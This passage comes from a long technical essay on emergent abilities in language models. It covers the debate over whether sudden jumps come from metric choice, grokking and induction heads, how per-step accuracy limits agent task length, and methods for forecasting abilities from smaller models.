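The team tested this account by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the team counted only exact answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to produce the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as *p*^*k* predicts.

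They also examined the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench. Over 92% of these appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The finding would be weaker evidence that the choice of metric produces the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. They also warned that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some are likely to show a jump by chance.

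Finally, the researchers created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly with size when the researchers measured average error. When they counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several in a row right.

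The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic results are much better evidence, because they come from scoring the same outputs in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The idea also challenged Wei and colleagues less than the title suggests. They had already warned that exact matching might disguise gradual improvement as emergence, and had found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores were still near chance.

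### When the whole answer matters

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact answers are often what people want. If someone asks for 15 + 23, 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point about an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many practical tasks are like this, especially those that require a chain of reasoning. A program with one serious bug may be useless even if the rest of the code is good.

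This reply is compatible with the measurement account. A model whose skill improves gradually can abruptly become more useful, and usefulness is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on it. The two sides disagree more about whether the underlying skill always improves gradually.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei points to tasks where the curve stays steep under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much a text overlaps with a reference answer. This is weak evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE can also change sharply when the error per token changes only slightly. Wei's better example is transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink.

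Multiple-choice tests are harder for the measurement account to explain. An answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, so the score does not depend on getting a series of steps right. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and measured the probability each gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. This measure is continuous, but it stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. On eight of the twelve benchmarks they tested, performance improved from the start.

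One continuous metric, the Brier score, did improve before that point. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. The score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers.

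Wei and colleagues had seen signs of this in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which lowered the loss on both right and wrong options. The two losses diverged only around the model size at which accuracy rose. The smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA may therefore be partly a decrease in overconfidence.

Chance can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which determine the initial connection strengths and the order of the data. They tested the models on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly could not. Once models were large enough to learn the task, the share that succeeded grew gradually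 with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they see a jump when one model comes from the failing group and the next from the successful one. The split remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss.

The team found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last layers with 80 different seeds and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to reply with one of the letters. At 10%, some runs still failed this way, while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or better. Much of this jump came from learning the test's format, which is a real change in the model but a less impressive one than learning 57 subjects. Resetting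 part of a finished model only approximates repeating all of pretraining, which would be far too expensive to do 80 times.

These results suggest that exact scoring explains much of the jump in arithmetic scores, but it doesn't explain every jump. Some abilities seem to stay absent until a model has learned enough, and the change inside the network at that point needs a separate explanation.

### Smooth in hindsight

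Even where a smooth metric exists, it may not have helped anyone predict the jump. Commenters in the forum thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* pointed out that anyone who knows the shape of a curve can almost always rescale it into a straight line. A metric chosen afterwards doesn't refute the original claim that nobody could predict these abilities.

Wei said he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. His team's loss curves had improved before the scores did, but the team could not tell from the curves when the scores would rise. In principle, one could forecast a larger model's score by extrapolating *p* to that model and raising it to the power *k*. This works for sums, where each digit is a step. But for many real tasks, as *Emergent abilities and grokking* notes, people may not know the right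 steps until someone has solved the task. The debate has since moved towards whether pretraining loss can predict scores, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also describes.

### How step accuracy limits the length of a task

The same arithmetic applies to agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, and any wrong step ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. The task length at which an agent has success rate *s* is therefore *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

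| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model completes half the time, from about 69 steps to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short benchmarks can make progress look slow while the length of the tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

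The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that even the tokens of an answer are not independent. Suppose a model attempts a set of ten-step problems and gets every step right in 90% of them and every step wrong in the rest. Its step accuracy is 90%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 35% of the problems, but it completes 90%.

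Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free after 15 turns. The team then edited the record of earlier answers to vary the share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including the larger ones. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the record had no errors, so the length of the text also mattered. Reasoning models did not become less accurate after seeing earlier errors.

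An agent that corrects its own mistakes can complete longer tasks. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five, only 0.2% of steps cause lasting damage. It then has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 346 steps, instead of 69. Self-correction could therefore make the tasks an agent can complete five times longer, even if its first attempt at each step doesn't improve. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes.

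It is hard to tell which of these effects is at work in real tasks. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. By METR's figures, they are a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

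But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. If an agent has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 5 steps and to 50% at about 32, a gap of more than sixfold. The agent's accuracy on each kind of task stays constant, but it seems to become more reliable as it goes along because it fails most of the hard tasks early and mostly easy ones remain.

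Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot rule out a rising risk of failure within each task. Running each task several times helps, since large differences in difficulty would make the same tasks fail repeatedly. Even then, one must assume that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt.

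## How a network can learn an ability abruptly

Some jumps in ability happen in the network itself, though a strict test can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Most of the evidence for jumps within the network comes from training runs that researchers followed step by step, often with networks small enough to analyze in detail afterwards.

### Grokking

After Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards found that their forgotten addition runs had succeeded, they and their colleagues studied the effect. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) named it after a science-fiction word for understanding something completely. They trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, mostly on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2, and modulo 97 the count returns to 0 after 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary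 symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trained on some of the equations in a table and had to fill in the rest.

In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the 9,312 equations for division modulo 97 and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little progress until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000, after 50 times as many steps as the network needed to learn the first half, would have concluded that it could only memorise.

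The long wait before the jump in this run is more remarkable than the jump itself. The published graph shows training steps on a logarithmic axis, which makes the climb look more sudden than it was. On a linear axis, the climb between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 would fill nine-tenths of the width.

The wait depends heavily on the amount of data. When the network was trained on between 25% and 30% of the equations in a table of ways to reorder five objects, each percentage point removed lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. Over five points, the wait becomes five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the wait mostly disappeared, and accuracy on new equations rose along with accuracy on the training set.

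Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher, asked in MIT Technology Review whether anyone can be confident that a model has stopped learning, since it may not have been trained for long enough. Grokking makes this a fair question, but more training may not always help. On the table for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues memorised their training equations but never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. The limit of 100,000 training steps may have been too low.

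### Taking the finished network apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs, and generalised to the others after about 10,000 passes through the data. The team then reconstructed the algorithm from the finished network's connections. The network had arranged the numbers around a circle, which turns addition into rotation:

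1. For a given frequency *k*, it represents the input *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It does the same for *b*.
2. It combines them with the school identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1 if *c* is correct and is smaller otherwise.
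4. It adds up the results for five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

The network needs no separate rule for wrap-around, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. Using a single frequency would be risky, since the best wrong answer would get a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But a wrong answer that scores almost as high at one frequency scores poorly at others, so adding the scores across frequencies clearly separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

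The team tested this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas, and the loss rose by only 3%.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for traces of it in earlier snapshots. They measured the restricted loss, which is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and the excluded loss, which is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. Removing them greatly increases the loss of a network that relies on the circuit but barely changes the loss of one that relies on memory.

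| Passes through the data | Ordinary losses | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises and the five frequencies play no part |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the circuit forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | The memorised solution disappears |

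The circuit formed gradually over thousands of training passes, while the usual curves showed no sign of it. Test performance jumped only after the circuit was in place. Until the jump, what the network had memorised interfered with its answers to new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of the memorised solution to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every connection slightly at each step. The circuit solves the task with smaller connections than memorisation needs, so once it works, weight decay gradually removes the memorised solution.

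Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions. The famous division run had no weight decay, however, so something else must have caused the grokking there. One candidate is the noise that came from computing each update on a small batch of equations. Power and colleagues found that noise helped networks to generalise.

In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between two circuits. The memorising circuit needs larger connections for every extra example, while the generalising circuit needs connections of the same size however many examples there are. If this account is right, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising when researchers train it further on a small enough part of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, lists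 this "ungrokking" among the account's confirmed predictions. Ungrokking supports the theory better than another fit to curves researchers had already seen would, because the theory predicted a new effect.

Predicting when a particular network will grok is much harder. The two hidden measures depend on knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda's team read off the finished network, and the team could not predict when the test loss would drop. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically build such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots.

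Grokking also depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the size of the network's connection weights at the start of training. This let them produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Ordinary networks rarely show such a long delay, perhaps because developers don't start them with weights of the size that causes it.

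### Plateaus with nothing to memorise

When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the gap between training and test loss vanished, but both losses stayed high for a while and then fell sharply together. This pattern, a long plateau followed by rapid improvement within one training run, is called abrupt learning. It differs from grokking, in which the network has already fitted its training data and only its performance on new data jumps. A developer who watches the training loss will therefore see abrupt learning when it happens but can miss grokking.

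*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied the plateau on a task called sparse parity. The network receives a random string of, say, 50 bits and must output whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, without being given which three. There are 19,600 possible trios, and a guess with two right bits and one wrong one does no better than a coin toss, so there is no partial credit to guide the search. The networks trained on fresh examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise. Most made no visible progress for a long time, and then their error quickly fell to zero.

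The team concluded that training makes continual progress that the loss doesn't show. Averaged over many examples, the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and training keeps amplifying that difference. The largest change in any connection since the start grew steadily while the loss was flat. Two other results are evidence against the network trying combinations at random until one works. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, but none of a million runs finished early. The finishing time also depended mainly on the initial connections and much less on which examples came up.

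They also analysed a simplified network in which the mathematics is exact. It splits the bits into *k* groups with one relevant bit in each, forms a weighted sum for every group and multiplies the sums together. The weight on each relevant bit then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three groups and equal weights *w*, this means

d*w*/d*t* = *w*², so *w* = 1/(1 − *t*) if *w* starts at 1.

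Halfway to *t* = 1, the weight has only doubled. It is ten times its original size at 90% of the way and a hundred times at 99%. The many irrelevant weights stay where they were, and their combined noise drowns out the relevant ones until these become very large. Barak and colleagues proved that, when the string is long, such a network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%, where guessing gives 50%. The score jumps even though the equation contains no threshold, because the weight grows faster as it gets larger and its early growth barely affects the score.

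The same task produced grokking when the team reused a small set of examples instead of drawing fresh ones. The two phenomena are therefore related, even though their training curves look different.

### Induction heads

GPT-3 could learn a new task from its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues traced at least part of this ability to a small circuit that forms abruptly during pretraining (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

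A transformer passes information between tokens through attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information mainly from those with high weights. An induction head completes patterns by the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If a story has already mentioned "the Dursleys" and the text now reads "the Durs", the induction head raises the probability of "leys". It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "leys" is marked as following "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, the induction head gives a high weight to the token with that mark and copies it. The rule works for any A and B, including random strings that never occurred in training.

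Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Before the rise, the models gave the correct token about 1.2 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, and afterward about 1.5 times as much. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas learning arithmetic, for example, would not.

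Some predictions got worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After the change, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, as one would expect of a circuit that repeats earlier patterns.

Induction heads might not have caused the in-context learning that appeared with them. The models might have learned at that point to combine their layers in general, which would make many other circuits possible too. So the researchers changed the architecture to let a single head match on the previous token. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop much in-context learning, now did, and larger models developed it earlier. The researchers also switched off individual heads in small models after training. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the induction heads were switched off. For large models,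 they had no such ablations and sometimes only 15 snapshots of a whole training run. They rate their evidence there as correlational.

Later experiments suggest why the circuit takes a while to form and then forms quickly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. During the plateau it got the easy first answer right and mostly repeated a single token for the rest, but the share of attention on the relevant numbers was already rising. Multiplying the attention on those numbers by ten shortened the plateau, and cutting it to a half or a fifth lengthened the plateau. The difficult part of this task was learning which numbers to attend to, since starting the network with the correct attention pattern removed the plateau, while starting it with the correct settings for the layers that process the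 information afterwards did not.

This difficulty grows with the length of the text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make it take four times as long.

### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

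*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how total loss can fall smoothly even if abilities arrive abruptly. In this model, a network learns a very large number of separate skills, called quanta, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a numbered list. The network either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The total loss curve looks smooth because it is the sum of thousands of small jumps.

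The model also accounts for the curve's shape. Suppose the *k*th most common skill is useful for a share of tokens proportional to *k*^−(*a*+1), and every skill lowers the loss equally on the tokens that need it. After a network has learned the first *n* skills, the excess loss comes from all the others:

excess loss ∝ Σ *k*^−(*a*+1) for *k* > *n*, which is approximately *n*^−*a* / *a*

This is a power law, like the scaling laws. With *a* = 0.5, learning four times as many skills halves the excess. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, four times the parameters also halve it. Data must grow more, eightfold, because rare skills appear in few examples. With the exponent of 0.083 that the team measured in the Pythia family of language models, halving the excess would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

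By the same formula, learning skill number *n* reduces the excess by a fraction of about *a*/*n*, so a new skill barely affects the total. With *a* = 0.5, the 100th skill reduces the excess by 0.5% and the 10,000th by 0.005%, although predictions on the tokens that need the skill may change completely. Induction heads leave a visible bump because so much text contains repetition.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 sparse-parity tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each task suddenly, and the average loss followed a smooth power law with roughly the predicted exponents. This proves that the mechanism can work, but the team had built the power law into the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether natural text has the same structure.

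The evidence from language models is weaker. The team compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but for most it fell at several, which fits the theory only if those tokens draw on several skills. The team then grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would adjust the smallest model's connections, hoping that each group would correspond to one skill. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but the test is weak because values of *a* anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44 would also fit.

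The team says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. The quantization model also treats skills as independent, although multiplication is surely easier to learn after addition. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from first principles, which supports part of the theory, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel instead of one at a time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Cagnetta and colleagues derived a power law from the statistics of text without assuming discrete skills, so a smooth power law is not evidence that networks learn skills abruptly.

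Looking for the jumps directly gives better evidence. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tracked the loss on each example separately and calculated how much of each change came from movement in a particular direction among the network's parameters. Then they grouped examples whose losses fell at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by the ordinary loss on each example recovered the positions of the digits. Splitting the loss by direction as well also recovered the skill of carrying, which had been invisible in the ordinary loss curves. The method also found interpretable groups in English text. A search through thousands of curves will always find some sudden drops, so the result is convincing because it matches a known skill like carrying.

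### Why the date varies between runs

Two networks with the same design and data can learn an ability at very different times, or one of them may never learn it. Zhao and colleagues found that their addition models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The successful group became the majority only at larger sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size may therefore see the first success well above the smallest size at which success is possible.

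They saw a similar split in grammar when they trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the true rule of English, which depends on sentence structure, and a cruder rule based on word order. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. With three layers, most of the 80 models scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100%, consistently following the true rule, and a few scored 0%, consistently following the cruder one.

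The overall loss does not predict this. In the team's experiments with Qwen, the training loss formed a single smooth cluster across 80 seeds, even though the MMLU scores split into two groups. A developer who trains one large model could not tell from its loss which group it belongs to.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues studied when abilities appear during pretraining, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to finish a string that the prompt had already shown once. All 20 models of the two largest sizes learned to do it, while some smaller ones never did. The point in training at which models learned it varied widely within each size, but larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, a continuous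 measure, still jumped between one snapshot and the next.

Abrupt learning during training helps explain jumps across model sizes. Suppose a developer stops every run after the same number of steps. If large models usually acquire an ability before that point and small ones would acquire it later, the ability will seem to require a large model, even though some of the small ones might only have needed more training or a luckier initialization.

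The researchers then tested what was missing just before a jump. They recorded which parts of a given prompt the attention heads attended to in the snapshot after the ability appeared, then imposed those patterns on the snapshot before, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the ability. The earlier model could evidently already process the right information, but its heads were not yet attending to it.

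The experiment is strong evidence about cause because it intervenes on the model instead of only observing it, but its scope is narrow. For most of training, the snapshots are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the patch brings an ability forward by less than 1% of the run. The team also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt it used to measure the result. Because the patterns must come from the later model, the method can't elicit an ability that no model has yet learned.

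On artificial tasks, where the right pattern is known, the team could supply it from the start. One task required the model to look at a few neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. The plateau grew with the length of the rows, and at 512 cells per row models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the team pushed models towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. Models with more attention heads also learned faster. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so extra heads make it more likely that one finds the pattern. If so, part of the benefit of scale comes from having more chances to find the pattern, which would explain why success is random for any one model but regular on average.

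### How far the small experiments carry

Unlike the networks in the original grokking experiments, a frontier model typically sees most of its text about once, so it has little opportunity to memorise the text in the way that preceded grokking. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay between memorisation and generalisation in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using ten snapshots from its pretraining. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. The model memorised different groups of text at different times, and its performance on related benchmark questions improved later, with a longer delay for harder material. They found no single moment at which the whole model began to generalise.

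The curves in that study look very sharp partly because of how the team grouped the benchmark questions. They sorted questions by the date from which the model always got them right, and any group sorted that way will show a jump on that date. The delay between training text and related questions is more informative, because the sorting doesn't require the questions to come second. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also found delayed generalisation during pretraining, for five kinds of grammatical rule.

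The case for real jumps in language models is therefore good for simple abilities such as copying, completing patterns and following grammatical rules, but much weaker for the abilities that people worry about or pay for. Baherwani's team studied only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and says that its results may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Nanda's analysis took a great deal of manual work, even though the network could only add. Writing a working program presumably draws on thousands of circuits, and if those form at different times, the ability could improve smoothly, as the loss does. It would jump only if one missing circuit kept all the others from working, or if several circuits formed at the same time.

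Outsiders would rarely see such a jump. Induction heads form over about 2.5 billion tokens of training, which is 1/4,000 of a 10-trillion-token run. The public sees only the finished model, months after the previous one, and can't tell whether a gain took an afternoon or the whole run. Abrupt learning matters more to the developer, who might test a snapshot for a dangerous ability, find nothing, and have a model with that ability a few days later.

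All of these experiments also concern pretraining or small networks trained from scratch, not reinforcement learning after pretraining. The random-reward runs of Mao and colleagues produced similar-looking results, in which a few lucky models improved enormously while most barely changed. But we cannot tell from scores alone whether a circuit suddenly formed in those few models or training only made an existing behavior more common.

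## Predicting an ability before it appears

A developer who could forecast a model's abilities before training it would know whether the run was worth the money and which safety tests to prepare. Developers can already forecast a model's loss with scaling laws. Predicting a particular ability from the loss, or from the scores of smaller models, is harder, and researchers have tried several methods.

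### From smaller models to a score

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes the best-known success. The company wanted to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each model, the researchers estimated the pass rate on each problem, which is the share of attempts that produce a working program. They averaged the negative logarithm of the pass rate over the problems and found that it fell roughly as a power of the training compute *C*:

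average of −ln(pass rate) = α*C*^−*k*

Suppose the average is 2 for one model and 1 for a second model with 100 times the compute. The formula then gives 0.5 for a third model with 100 times the compute of the second. These averages correspond to typical pass rates of 14%, 37% and 61%. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so the method detects early progress that an ordinary score would hide.

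OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished, and most were accurate. But the team left out the 15 hardest problems, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and GPT-4 fell clearly short of the forecast only on the easiest group. An ability could appear suddenly on the problems that small models never solve, so the method worked on the problems where a sudden gain was least likely.

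The same report includes a case where extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A more general method uses a scaling law to predict a model's loss on the text of the correct answers, then converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to smaller models. For two open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, its forecasts came within 2 points on four of eight benchmarks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four.

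The second step, predicting accuracy from loss, is the weaker one, especially for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct option from 30% to 35%, while the probability of the most likely wrong option rises from 25% to 40%. The loss on the correct answer improves from 1.20 to 1.05, but the model now picks the wrong option. A forecaster can't tell from the loss on correct answers how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

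In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho collected existing data on how performance on downstream tasks scales in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. A simple law, linear after a suitable transformation, fitted well in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could also alter the trend completely. A good fit on one set of models and tests is therefore weak evidence that the same formula will fit another.

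Alyssa Vance had reached an even more pessimistic conclusion in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a forum post from May 2022. She asked whether the tasks on which a model family improved most after one increase in size were also those on which it improved most after the next. For Google's PaLM, the gains between 8 and 62 billion parameters explained about 4% of the variation in the gains between 62 and 540 billion. The result for DeepMind's Gopher was similar.

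Her method exaggerates the problem somewhat. If the 62-billion-parameter model does well on a test by luck, the first gain looks too large and the second too small, which lowers the measured correlation. Suppose true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A true correlation of 0.25 would then be measured as zero. But even a correlation of 0.25 would be little use for predicting which task will improve next. Forecasters can predict an average over many tasks much better, because the errors partly cancel, but a developer can't use that average to determine whether the model can write a working cyberattack.

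### Bringing an ability forward by finetuning

Charlie Snell and colleagues asked in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) whether one could tell when a larger model would do better on a task, given only models that perform at chance on it.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" shows that finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does. With more examples, it appears in weaker models still. The prediction method is to finetune a series of small models on different amounts of data, record the pretraining loss at which accuracy rises above chance for each amount, and fit a curve to these losses. Extending the curve towards very little data gives the loss at which a model should manage the task from a prompt alone. A scaling law can then convert that loss into the compute needed to reach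 it.

They tested this on four benchmarks where larger open models had already shown a jump, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In some cases they could predict the jump using only models with a quarter of the compute, whose ordinary scores did not show it. Their method also doesn't need a later model that already has the ability, whereas Baherwani's team had to take its attention patches from one.

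However, a fourfold increase would have covered only a small part of the gap between the two largest Gopher models in Wei's comparison. The method also requires examples to finetune on. These are easy to find for a test of school maths, but not for an ability that nobody has imagined or that no human can demonstrate.

Finetuning a small model is useful to a developer even without the curve. If a few hundred examples are enough to produce a dangerous ability, the ability is probably close to appearing without finetuning, and someone with access to the model's weights could bring it out the same way.

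### Comparing public models

Both methods described so far need a series of models trained the same way, which few people outside the large companies can afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead used the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying numbers per model could account for nearly all the variation in scores, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others.

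Within each family of models, these numbers rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, but family made little difference between models with the same numbers. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to performance on a harder task. Using data from weaker models, they predicted several abilities that others had called emergent. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

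This method takes little compute and covers a wide range of model sizes, but it works only as long as new models resemble old ones. A new kind of training that improved mathematical ability but not general knowledge would change how scores on the tests relate to each other. Leaked test questions can also distort the forecast. Qwen's score on MATH-500 came partly from memorized questions, so a forecaster who took it as a sign of general ability would expect too much of the model on other tasks.

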